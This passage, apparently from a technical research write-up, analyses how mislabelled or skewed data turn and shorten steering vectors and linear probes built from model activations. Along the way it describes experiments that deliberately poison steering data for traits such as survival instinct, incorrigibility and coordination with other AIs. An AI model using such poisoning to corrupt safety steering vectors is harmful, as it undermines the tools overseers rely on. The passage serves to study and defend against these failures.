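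The swap experiment by Anderson and colleagues is of this kind, so the cosine that hardly moved for survival instinct was measured against the clean vector. Under the formula, a model with thousands of dimensions can give this result only if the pair differences scatter very little. With 40% of the 800 pairs swapped, a cosine of 0.99 would require q to be about 0.7, which means the scatter is smaller than Δ itself. The clean vector would then be almost identical to Δ, so it would not matter which of the two was used for the comparison, though it would for a behaviour whose pair differences vary more.

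Anderson and colleagues also repeated some experiments with 8,068 training examples. The results varied much less from run to run, but corruption did about as much harm on average. We would expect this if most of the harm came from the shorter vector, because extra data reduces random turning but not attenuation.

### Strong regularisation and the textbook correction

The mean difference is closely related to a trained classifier. A ridge classifier chooses weights w so that the score w·x comes close to the label, coded +1 or −1, while a penalty γ‖w‖² keeps the weights small. With the activations as the columns of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, the solution is

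w = (XXᵀ/n + γI)⁻¹ Xy/n

As γ grows, γI dominates the matrix in brackets, so w approaches Xy/(nγ). Xy/n is the mean operator from the previous section. On activations centred on their overall mean, it equals 2n₊n₋/n² times the difference between the group means, so strong regularisation makes w approximately proportional to the mean difference.

El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how label errors affect ridge classifiers when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. Their main theorem assumes two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, so that Δ = 2μ, and unit variance in every dimension. In the limit, the score of a new example follows a normal distribution. For the "naive" classifier, which takes the labels at face value, with a share s of all labels wrong,

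mean score = ±(1 − 2s)m

mean squared score = (1 − 2s)²κ + N

Here m, κ and N do not depend on the label errors. N is the contribution of sampling error and vanishes when examples far outnumber dimensions. Label errors shrink every term except N, just as in the triangle they shrink the signal but not the perpendicular error. With balanced classes and very strong regularisation, the theorem gives exactly the cosine formula above.

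El Firdoussi and Seddik tested a well-known correction by Natarajan and colleagues, which reweights the loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on correct labels. In a ridge classifier, the correction multiplies labelled positives by (1 − ρ₋ + ρ₊)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) and labelled negatives by (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). When the two flip rates are equal, both factors are 1/(1 − 2ρ), so the correction changes the length of w but not its direction. When they differ, it restores the mean score to its clean value but also amplifies the sampling error. That error is very small with few dimensions, but with many dimensions this "unbiased" classifier can do worse than the naive one.

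They tried this on Amazon reviews, with 1,600 examples in 400 dimensions. The negative class made up 30% of the examples, and 40% of that class was mislabelled. The table shows accuracy on book reviews, next to the effective sample sizes that their variance formulas imply under strong regularisation.

| Positives mislabelled | Effective size: naive | Effective size: unbiased | Effective size: optimised | Accuracy: naive | Accuracy: unbiased | Accuracy: optimised |
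|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 185 | 149 | 363 | 72.7% | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| 40% | 64 | 64 | 301 | 66.8% | 66.7% | 75.7% |
| 50% | 6 | 16 | 267 | 55.4% | 59.5% | 75.3% |

The effective sizes predict the order correctly in every row. The correction hurts at 30%, makes practically no difference at 40%, where the two flip rates are equal, and helps at 50%. A classifier trained on the true labels scored 78.8%.

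The comparison favours the naive classifier more than most real data would. In the theorem the two classes sit on opposite sides of the origin, so the overall mean lies on the same line as Δ, and unequal flip rates cannot turn the mean operator as they did in the previous section. The correction's only benefit is then to restore lost signal. On activations with a large shared component it would also remove a systematic turn, and that could easily outweigh some extra sampling error.

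The weights of the optimised classifier in the table maximise the accuracy that the theorem predicts. The formula for them is equivalent to weighting each labelled group by one minus twice its contamination rate. In the first row, 20% of the labelled positives and 54% of the labelled negatives are wrong, so the weights are 0.61 and −0.08. The second weight is negative because most of the labelled negatives are truly positive, so the group counts slightly as evidence for the positive class. This method requires knowing the error rates and the point halfway between the classes. A plain difference of group means uses neither, and its effective sample sizes in the three rows would be 107, 45 and 11.

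How well strong regularisation works depends on how evenly the variance is spread across directions. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, cite proofs that no classifier beats the averaging estimator it produces when the classes are balanced, the labels are correct and the variance is equal in every direction. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, studied uneven variance with more dimensions than examples. As long as no direction dominated, a larger penalty always helped, and the averaging estimator was the best of the ridge family. When one direction had far more variance than the rest, their simulations showed the error falling and then rising as the penalty grew. In some of these cases, the best classifier had no penalty.

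### How widely pair differences scatter in real models

The formulas depend on q, which varies widely in real models. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed trait directions for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat from multiple-choice questions with matching and non-matching answers. The individual pair differences pointed in much the same direction as their average for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, but they were widely dispersed for the six hardest, with some perpendicular to the average. Vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied greatly between samples, while those built from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other.

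*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same 36 datasets, compares vectors from small subsets with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so these figures slightly overestimate the cosine with Δ. For a dataset with a cosine of exactly 0.9 at 100 pairs, the formulas give q ≈ 31 and a cosine with Δ of about 0.87.

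Scatter also makes the pair differences longer relative to the average difference. Braun divided the length of each pair difference by the length of the average difference and found ratios near 1 for behaviours that were easy to steer and higher ratios for the rest. The mean of the squared ratio is about 1 + q, so a typical ratio of 3 would mean q ≈ 8.

Prompt format matters at least as much as the behaviour. The figures above come from prompts that differ only in an answer token at the end, such as "A" or "B". Braun also used prompts that instruct the model to show or avoid the behaviour, with no answer filled in. Ten such pairs were enough to give a cosine above 0.95 with the reference vector on most datasets. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to q ≈ 1.1.

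| Pair differences | 100 pairs, no swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely scattered (q = 31) | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Well aligned (q = 1.1) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Persona vectors also come from opposing instructions, so they may resemble the second row, although their activations are averaged over whole answers rather than read at the end of a prompt. But low scatter doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the trait. If every positive example contains a similar instruction, that instruction's effect on the activations is part of every pair difference and so part of Δ. Different prompt formats can also each give a stable vector without giving the same one. Braun and colleagues found cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 for vectors built from the same questions with different formats.

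Datasets are often small enough in practice for sampling error to matter. Many persona vectors, for example, are computed from a few hundred answers per trait. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed at least 350.

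Checkervarty traced the difference to variety within the concept. Within any single kind of conversation, the probe needed about the same amount of data for every concept. But examples of one kind of high-stakes situation helped the probe with nearly all the others, while examples of one kind of failure to follow instructions helped much less with the rest. A mean difference should have the same problem. If a trait takes several forms with different directions, the differences between those directions count as scatter and raise q, which lowers the error rate the vector can tolerate.

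Researchers can estimate the random turning in their own data without knowing q, Δ or the error rate. They split the dataset in half at random, keeping matched pairs together, and compute a vector from each half. If the cosine between these two vectors is c, the vector from the whole dataset has a cosine of about √(2c/(1 + c)) with the direction that unlimited data of the same quality would give. For example, c = 0.8 gives about 0.94. The estimate includes the extra turning from random label errors, since these affect the two halves independently. It doesn't include the effect of errors that shift both vectors the same way, such as a judge consistently mislabelling long answers.

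## Mislabelling that depends on the example turns the vector

If a judge favours long answers, the positive group ends up with too many of them, and the trait vector gains a length component. The same component appears in every dataset the judge labels, so collecting more data does not average it away. Errors of this kind are probably common. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test showing that the naturally occurring label errors in Clothing1M, a large set of clothing images, depended on the image.

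### The covariance formula

Let y be +1 for a truly positive text and −1 for a truly negative one. Let ρ(x) be the chance that a text with activation x gets the wrong label, and let ρ̄ be the average of ρ(x) over all texts. Suppose first that the two true classes are the same size, and that the two labelled groups are also the same size.

With equal groups, the difference between the group means is twice the average of label times activation, which is twice the mean operator of Patrini and colleagues. A wrong label reverses the sign of a text's contribution. On average, a text therefore contributes (1 − 2ρ(x))·y·x instead of y·x, and the noisy difference is Δ minus four times the average of ρ(x)·y·x. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average of y·x is Δ/2, so

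noisy difference = (1 − 2ρ̄)Δ − 4·Cov(ρ(x), y·x)

The first term is the shortening from random errors. The second is a vector whose entries are each the covariance between the flip rate and the product of y and the matching activation entry. This vector is zero if the flip rate is the same for every text. Otherwise it can point in any direction, including one unrelated to the trait.

An equivalent form is easier to picture. Let e₊ be the mean activation of the mislabelled positives and e₋ that of the mislabelled negatives. If both classes have the same average flip rate, then

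noisy difference = Δ − 2ρ̄(e₊ − e₋)

Random errors make e₊ − e₋ equal to Δ, which gives (1 − 2ρ̄)Δ again. The vector keeps its direction whenever e₊ − e₋ is parallel to Δ. Mislabelled texts can therefore be quite unusual without turning the vector, as long as they are unusual in the same way in both classes. For example, if the judge mislabels only long answers, and does so equally often in each class, the extra length appears in both e₊ and e₋ and cancels. The vector turns if the judge labels short positives as negative and long negatives as positive.

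When the groups are unequal, one first subtracts the overall mean activation from every x. With π for the true share of positives and q for the labelled share, the formula becomes

noisy difference = [π(1 − π)(1 − 2ρ̄)Δ − Cov(ρ(x), y·x)] / [q(1 − q)]

### A labeller swayed by tone

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the trait and one for an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Each is +1 or −1, independently of the other, so the clean vector is (2, 0). The labeller tends to mistake confidence for the trait, so it errs 40% of the time when tone and trait disagree and never when they agree. With 100 texts of each kind, the labels come out as follows.

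| Trait | Tone | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Confident | 100 | 0 |
| Present | Hesitant | 60 | 40 |
| Absent | Confident | 40 | 60 |
| Absent | Hesitant | 0 | 100 |

Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong. The positive group has mean (0.6, 0.4) and the negative group (−0.6, −0.4), so the vector is (1.2, 0.8). Random flips at 20% would also shrink the trait component to 0.6 of its clean value, but they would give (1.2, 0), whereas this vector has turned 34 degrees towards tone. In the formula, the trait entry of y·x is always 1, so its covariance with the flip rate is zero. The tone entry is −1 only for the texts on which the labeller errs, so its covariance with the flip rate is −0.2, which adds 0.8 to the vector's tone component.

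The angle depends on how strongly the activations represent the irrelevant feature. The last column of the next table is for a tone entry of ±3 instead of ±1.

| Labels wrong overall | Turn, tone as strong as the trait | Turn, tone three times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6° | 18° |
| 10% | 14° | 37° |
| 20% | 34° | 63° |
| 25% | 45° | 72° |

With the stronger tone, the vector at 20% errors is (1.2, 2.4), longer than the clean vector, so a normal length is not evidence that the labels are correct.

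The vector can turn even when the labeller makes only one kind of error. If it wrongly accepts 40% of the confident negatives and makes no other mistakes, 10% of all labels are wrong and the vector turns 14 degrees, the same as when the 10% includes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected examples.

More data removes only the random part of the error. The next table uses the 225-dimensional example from the previous section, with a clean vector of length 3, a tone feature as strong as the trait, and 20% of labels wrong.

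| Examples | Cosine with Δ, random errors | Cosine with Δ, tone-linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.83 |

With 200 examples, most of the error comes from sampling, and the two kinds of mislabelling do similar harm. With 8,000, nearly all the remaining error comes from tone. The split-half check would not detect this error, because the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.95 with each other, which would give an estimate of 0.99 for the full vector.

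The noisy labels still contain enough information to separate trait from tone, since 60% of them are right even for the two kinds of text that cause trouble. Menon and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the flip rate at each input x is below one half and the same for both classes, a method that learns the best classifier for the noisy labels also learns the best one for the true labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) extended this to flip rates that also differ by class. When every text has a definite class, their condition is that each kind of text gets the right label more than half the time. These results apply to classifiers flexible enough to fit the data. A difference of means has no such guarantee, because it only reflects that the positive group contains more confident texts.

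### How far a few errors can turn the vector

Mislabelling turns the vector most when it depends on a direction in which activations vary a lot. In the uneven version of the 225-dimensional example, one direction perpendicular to Δ has a variance of 125, or a standard deviation of about 11. If the labeller gets 5% of each class wrong, the errors could be the positives that lie lowest along this direction and the negatives that lie highest. If the activations are normally distributed, these texts lie on average about two standard deviations from their class mean. The trait component of the vector then falls from 3 to 2.7, while the component along the high-variance direction is 4.6, so the vector turns by 60 degrees. If the direction had a variance of 1, the vector would turn by 9 degrees.

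This is the worst case for that error rate, and few labellers would make errors so neatly sorted. But it shows why an error rate alone can't bound the rotation. When 95% of the labels are correct overall, the vector may have no systematic turn, or it may point mostly at something other than the trait.

### Matched pairs

For matched pairs with differences d, if the chance of a swap varies between pairs, the formula becomes

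noisy difference = (1 − 2ρ̄)Δ − 2·Cov(ρ, d)

The question's own contribution cancels in d, so a swap rate that depends on the topic turns the vector if the trait takes different forms across topics, but not if it looks the same in all of them.

Suppose a dataset is drawn equally from two source files, and the average pair difference is (5, 2) in file A and (1, 6) in file B, so Δ is (3, 4). A bug swaps 40% of the pairs in file A and none in file B. File A's average shrinks to (1, 0.4), and the combined vector becomes (1, 3.2), which is 20 degrees away from Δ and mostly reflects file B's version of the trait. The same number of swaps spread evenly over both files would give (1.8, 2.4), which is shorter than Δ but points in the same direction.

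### Errors on borderline cases

Many labelling errors occur in texts that are hard to classify, such as answers that show the trait only partly. Menon and colleagues call these errors boundary-consistent noise and consider them a reasonable model of human annotation. They define the flip rate for each class as depending only on a score that ranks texts by how likely they are to be positive. The rate is highest where both classes are equally likely and falls on either side. The definition also requires that, as the score rises, the flip rate for positives does not rise relative to the rate for negatives. They proved that, under these conditions, a text that is more likely to be truly positive is also more likely to be labelled positive.

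Borderline errors shorten the vector less than random ones because the mislabelled texts from the two classes lie close together, so swapping them changes the averages little. Suppose the scores along Δ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and class means of 1.5 and −1.5. The labeller tosses a coin for every text that scores between −1 and 1, and labels the rest correctly. This makes 15% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled positives have an average score of 0.39 and the mislabelled negatives −0.39, a gap of 0.79, compared with 3 for random errors. The vector keeps 0.92 of its length, compared with 0.70 under random errors at the same rate.

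Borderline errors leave the direction intact if two conditions hold. First, the mean activations at each score all lie on one straight line. Second, the true class and the label errors depend on the activation only through the score. The mean of each labelled group is then an average of points on that line, so it lies on the line too, whether or not the labels are correct. The clean and noisy vectors therefore both run along the line.

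This is a known result about regression with an unknown curve. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) proves that, for elliptical data (data whose distribution has ellipsoidal contours, such as the normal), the direction of the covariance between outcome and data does not depend on the shape of the curve linking the score to the outcome. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) traces the estimator behind this result to Brillinger in 1983 and gives the straight-line property as the usual assumption. *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs* (2019) notes that the argument uses only that property, so the data need not be normal. Boundary-consistent noise changes the curve linking the score to the label but leaves the score unchanged, so the direction stays the same.

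Two normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix also meet the condition if the score is the one that best separates them. Other scores may not meet it. If the labeller treats texts as borderline based on something other than the best-separating score, its errors can add a component that does not lie along the line through the class means.

Chhikara and McKeon (1982), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Misallocation in Training Samples*, studied the case of two normally distributed classes for a NASA programme that mapped crops from satellite data. The programme's analysts labelled the training samples by looking at the same measurements the classifier would use, much as a judge reads the text whose activations go into the average. In their model, the chance of a labelling error rises as a sample moves from its own class mean towards the other one. These errors shift the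 boundary between the classes but leave it perpendicular to the line between the means (in coordinates that equalise the variances).

They compared such errors with random ones for two equally common classes whose means were two standard deviations apart. With correct labels and unlimited data, the classifier gets 15.9% of new samples wrong. Mislabelling 40% of one class at random raises this to 30.0%. When the errors depend on position, the figure is 26.2% if the chance of an error jumps to one half beyond a threshold, and 22.5% if it rises gradually. With 20% of one class mislabelled, threshold errors make the mean difference 3% longer than it is with correct labels, while random errors make it 17% shorter. Threshold errors can lengthen it because they move positives that look like negatives into the negative group, so the labels separate the texts by appearance more cleanly than the true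 classes do.

Real activations may not meet the straight-line condition. Anderson and colleagues suspect that several standard methods for finding outliers failed on their steering data partly because the activations were not normally distributed. A more concrete worry is that borderline texts often share features that clear cases lack, such as hedging. Suppose the second entry of each activation represents hedging. Half of the positives are clear, with activation (3, 0), and half are borderline and hedged, with (1, 2). Half of the negatives are clear, with (−3, 0), and half are borderline and hedged, with (−1, 2). Δ is then (4, 0).

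If the labeller gets 40% of the borderline texts wrong in both classes, hedging stays equally common in the two groups, and the vector is (3.2, 0). It keeps 0.8 of its length, compared with 0.6 for random errors at the same overall rate of 20%. But if the labeller marks 40% of the borderline positives as negative and makes no other errors, hedged texts move from the positive group to the negative one. The vector becomes (3.75, −0.42), which is 6 degrees away from Δ and points slightly against hedging. A strict or lenient labeller can therefore turn the vector even if all its errors are on borderline cases.

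### Text from a third source

Refusals and other texts that belong to neither class can turn the vector if they enter only one group. If refusals make up a share γ of the positive group and have mean activation m, the vector can be written as

(1 − γ)Δ + γ(m − μ₋)

The first term is a shortened trait vector, and the second points from the negative class mean to the mean of the refusals. In the running example, the positive class mean is (5, 6) and the negative class mean is (2, 2), so Δ is (3, 4). If refusals with mean (10, 1) make up 20% of the positive group, the positive mean becomes (6, 5) and the vector becomes (4, 3). The vector has turned about 16 degrees, but its length is still 5.

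Refusals probably differ from ordinary answers in many ways besides lacking the trait, so m may be far from both class means. Suppose refusals show no more of the trait than the negatives do, but m lies four times the length of Δ from the negative mean, in a direction perpendicular to Δ. If 5% of the positive examples are refusals, the vector turns by 12 degrees, and if 10% are, it turns by 24 degrees. This matters for the traits that models most often refuse to show, such as evil. Subtracting an "evil" vector turned this way to make a model safer would also push the model away from refusing.

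If the negative group contains a share γ′ of the same material, the vector becomes

(1 − γ)Δ + (γ − γ′)(m − μ₋)

The second term cancels when both groups contain the same share of refusals, as with the junk text earlier. With 20% refusals in each group, the vector in the example is (2.4, 3.2), or 0.8 times (3, 4). With 20% in the positive group and 10% in the negative one, it is (3.2, 3.1), which is turned 9 degrees from (3, 4). If both groups start with similar shares of refusals, a filter that removes them from only one group can therefore turn the vector more than leaving them in would.

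Equal shares cancel only if the material has the same mean activation on both sides, as random text should.

### Examples of another behaviour

Anderson and colleagues also tested foreign material that does not cancel. They replaced some of the training pairs for one behaviour with pairs for another, such as replacing examples of willingness to coordinate with other AIs by examples of incorrigibility (resisting changes to one's goals). Each replacement pair has a positive and a negative answer of its own, so if the other behaviour has the trait direction Δ′ and a share c of the pairs are replacements, the result is

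(1 − c)Δ + cΔ′

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the vector turned towards the other behaviour's vector, as the formula predicts. Its cosine with the clean vector and its length along that vector both changed, whereas swapped answers had mainly affected the length.

The harm depended on how the two behaviours were related. The clean vectors for coordination and incorrigibility had a cosine of −0.67, so they pointed in roughly opposite directions. If the two vectors were equally long, replacing 30% of the pairs would turn the vector by 24 degrees and reduce its component along Δ to half the clean length. Coordination and power-seeking had a cosine of 0.80, so under the same assumption, replacing 30% would turn the vector by only 11 degrees and leave 0.94 of the length along Δ. The steering results fit this pattern. Mixing in pairs from an opposed behaviour weakened steering towards the intended behaviour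 and usually introduced the other one. Pairs from a related behaviour had smaller and less consistent effects on the intended behaviour, and in several cases strengthened it, but they still introduced a bias towards the other one.

The results mostly held in two larger models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, though in a few cases the other behaviour did not become stronger. The harm also remained when the researchers repeated the experiment on one opposed pair with the larger training set.

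The researchers inserted these examples on purpose, as an attacker might, and probably in larger amounts than a careless labeller would let through. A judge that confuses two traits would put texts with the wrong trait in the positive group without matching texts in the negative group. The third-source formula would then apply, with m as the mean activation of those texts.

### Skewed data with correct labels

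A vector can turn in the same way when every label is correct but the training data are skewed. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) studied skewed data using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the prompts into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

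They computed each concept's vector as its mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. On the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the over-represented topic, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the topic could be at most 0.53. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data. When the researchers used the known topic labels to remove the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583. The topic component therefore seems to account for the whole loss.

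Label errors that depend on content cause this kind of skew because they give the two labelled groups different mixes of topic, tone or length. The skew is usually milder than in this experiment. In the tone example, where 20% of labels are wrong, 70% of the texts labelled positive sound confident, compared with 30% of those labelled negative, even though tone is unrelated to the trait across the texts as a whole.

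## Mean differences compared with trained linear probes under label noise

Researchers who want a detector often train a linear probe instead of subtracting means. Neither method is always better when labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the mean difference keeps its direction, while a logistic probe's direction can shift until the probe does no better than guessing, even with unlimited data. But the mean difference may separate the classes poorly even with correct labels. Least squares can avoid both problems, though it is more sensitive to sampling error.

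### A dataset that defeats logistic regression

Training a probe means choosing weights w that minimise an average loss. With labels y coded +1 and −1, the loss depends on the margin y(w·x), which is positive when the probe's prediction matches the label. The logistic loss, for example, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) took any smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as the margin grows, and any flip rate below 50%, and constructed a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. After random label flips at that rate, the classifier that minimises the loss gets half of the examples wrong.

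Their dataset has four examples, all positive, where γ is a small positive number:

- (1, 0)
- (γ, 5γ)
- (γ, −γ), which appears twice

The classifier has no intercept, so it labels an activation positive when w·x is above zero. The weights (1, 0) get all four examples right. Adding the mirror image of each example as a negative, such as (−1, 0) for (1, 0), gives two balanced classes. Each mirror image has the same margin as its original, so the best weights stay the same. By symmetry, an intercept would not help.

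Suppose γ is 0.02 and 10% of the labels are flipped. The logistic loss on an example is lowest when the predicted probability is 90%, the share of its labels that are correct, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2. A first weight of 2.2 gives (1, 0) this score but gives the other examples scores of only 0.04. Increasing the first weight further would raise those scores, but every flipped copy of (1, 0) would then add a large loss. Increasing the second weight instead lowers the total loss, because it raises the score of (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each (γ, −γ). The loss is lowest at weights of about (2.45, 9.27), where both copies of (γ, −γ) score −0.14 and are misclassified.

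The mean difference for the same data is (0.53, 0.03), which classifies every example correctly. Random label flips shorten it without changing its direction, so with enough data it stays correct at every flip rate below 50%.

A mean difference over balanced classes counts every example equally, but in logistic regression an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability that the probe currently gives to the opposite label. A mislabelled example far from the boundary therefore has the strongest pull. At the minimum above, each correctly labelled copy of (1, 0) has a pull of 0.08 and each flipped copy has a pull of 0.92, so one flipped copy outweighs nine correct ones.

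This is a worst case, and it requires a γ small enough for the noise rate. Logistic regression fails on this dataset only if γ is below about 0.057 when 10% of labels are flipped, or below 0.0085 when 1% are flipped. A probe that gets half the examples wrong can also still rank them better than chance. In the mirrored dataset, the failed probe has an AUC of 0.75.

This failure can't happen for many kinds of data. A probe with an intercept and unlimited data also keeps its direction, whatever convex loss it uses, if two conditions hold. The class and the label errors must depend on the activation only through a score, as with the harmless borderline errors in the previous section, and the mean activations at each score must lie on one straight line. Replacing the probe's outputs at each value of the true score by their average can't raise a convex loss, and the straight-line condition makes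 that average a linear function of the true score. Two normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix meet both conditions if labels flip at a fixed rate in each class. Long and Servedio's dataset breaks the straight-line condition, because under the correct weights (1, 0) the mean activation is (γ, γ) at score γ, (−γ, −γ) at score −γ and (1, 0) at score 1.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, blame the failure on the restriction to linear classifiers, not on the loss or the training algorithm. A more flexible classifier can fit a 90% probability at every point in the dataset. That helps with detection, but a nonlinear classifier does not provide a single vector for steering.

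### The loss that the mean difference minimises

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, looked for a convex loss that random flips can't mislead. They found one by modifying the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which support vector machines use. The hinge loss is zero for every margin above 1. Without that floor it becomes the "unhinged" loss:

loss = 1 − y(w·x)

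This loss has no minimum by itself, because longer weights can always lower it further. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the minimum is at

w = (1/λ) × average of y·x

This average is the mean operator, so with equal classes, subtracting means amounts to training a probe with the unhinged loss.

The proof of robustness is short. Suppose a loss ℓ has the property that, for any score v, the losses under the two labels add up to a constant C. For the unhinged loss, (1 − v) + (1 + v) = 2. If labels flip with probability ρ, the expected loss on an example is

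(1 − ρ)ℓ(y, v) + ρℓ(−y, v) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(y, v) + ρC

The noisy loss is thus the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so all classifiers rank in the same order under both. Van Rooyen and colleagues call this strong robustness and prove that a loss has it only if its losses for the two labels add up to a constant. If both are also convex, each equals a constant minus a convex function, so each is also concave and must be a straight line. The unhinged loss is therefore the only convex loss with strong robustness, up to scaling and added constants.

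*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) extends the uniqueness result to more than two classes, assuming that the loss treats all classes alike. The loss is the average score over all classes minus the score of the labelled class. For a linear classifier with equally common classes, minimising this loss gives each class a weight vector that points along that class's mean minus the average of all the class means. Xenos and colleagues used this vector for their ten steering concepts.

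Van Rooyen and colleagues tested the losses on Long and Servedio's dataset. In each of 125 trials, they drew 800 training examples, flipped some of the labels and measured the error on 1,000 test examples. They used no intercept and almost no regularisation.

| Labels flipped | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
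| 30% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 49% | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The hinge results varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.27 at 10% noise. The unhinged loss made no errors up to 40% noise. At 49%, its vector keeps only 2% of its length, so sampling error can easily reverse it. A reversed vector misclassifies every example, and the standard deviation of 0.48 is consistent with this happening in about a third of the trials.

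### Strong regularisation gives the same vector

A strong penalty on the length of w can turn an ordinary probe into a mean difference. It keeps the weights small and every score close to zero, where a smooth loss is nearly linear and so behaves like the unhinged loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that, as the penalty grows, the direction of w approaches that of the mean operator for every twice-differentiable loss in Long and Servedio's class, including the logistic loss. El Firdoussi and Seddik's ridge classifier has the same limit.

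With the hinge loss, the match is exact once λ reaches R², where R is the length of the longest activation. The penalty then keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no example reaches the flat part of the loss. If the longest activation has 3,584 entries of typical size 1, its length is about 60, so λ would have to be about 3,600. The required λ depends on the scale of the activations, so a penalty that is strong at one layer may be weak at another.

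The penalty must be on the squared length. Long and Servedio showed that limiting the sum of the classifier's absolute weights (L1 regularisation) does not prevent the failure. They used positive examples at (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), and counted the first slightly more heavily. For small γ, the L1 limit makes the classifier use only the first entry, so it gets (−γ, 2γ) wrong. The mean difference uses both entries and gets both examples right if (2γ, −γ) has less than 25% more weight than (−γ, 2γ).

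They also proved that stopping training early can fail, but only for boosting algorithms that adjust one weight at a time. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and its first step from zero is along the mean operator, so stopping very early has much the same effect as a strong penalty.

### Least squares and Fisher's discriminant

Square loss, (1 − y(w·x))², is robust for a different reason. Its two values do not add up to a constant, so it lacks strong robustness. But with an intercept, the weights that minimise it are

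w = T⁻¹ × Cov(x, y)

where T is the covariance matrix of all the activations together. Label errors can't change T, because its calculation doesn't use labels. They affect only Cov(x, y), which is a multiple of the difference between the labelled groups' means. Errors at a fixed rate shorten that difference without turning it, so they do the same to w. This holds even if the flip rates differ between the classes, as long as they add up to less than 1. Van Rooyen and colleagues give a version of the argument for symmetric noise and credit the result to Manwani and Sastry (2013).

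Least squares gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. Suppose Δ is (3, 3) and the activations have within-class variances of 1 and 25 along the two coordinates. If the activations are normally distributed, projecting them onto Δ gives an AUC of 0.80. Fisher's direction is (3, 0.12), which gives 0.98. With unlimited data, random label errors don't change either AUC.

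The two directions in this example are 43 degrees apart even though both come from correct labels, so the angle between a trained probe and Δ is a poor measure of the harm from label errors. It is better to compare the noisy probe with the same kind of probe trained on clean labels.

Least squares has to invert an estimated covariance matrix. For activations with 3,584 entries, this matrix has about 6.4 million distinct values, and a dataset of a few hundred answers can't determine them without regularisation. Inverting a badly estimated matrix magnifies sampling error in directions that appear to have little variance. A mean difference avoids this problem because it doesn't use the covariance.

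### Keeping the direction doesn't make it a good one

Robustness only guarantees that a method does as well with noisy labels as with clean ones. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) replied to van Rooyen and colleagues with a dataset on which the unhinged loss fails even when all the labels are correct. All the examples are positive, with a quarter at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. With γ = 0.05, the mean vector is (0.29, 0.20), which gives (γ, −2γ) a score just below zero and so misclassifies half of the examples.

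The experiment in Long and Servedio's earlier paper provides another case, which they did not discuss. They generated 4,000 examples with 21 features, each +1 or −1, such that a majority vote of the features always gave the correct class. After flipping 10% of the labels, they trained three boosting algorithms, whose training errors averaged 27% to 33%. A mean difference would do worse because it gives each of the first eleven features about 4.5 times the weight of each of the other ten. In half of the examples, only five of those eleven features agree with the class, so the mean difference misclassifies all of those examples and has an error of 50% with or without the flips.

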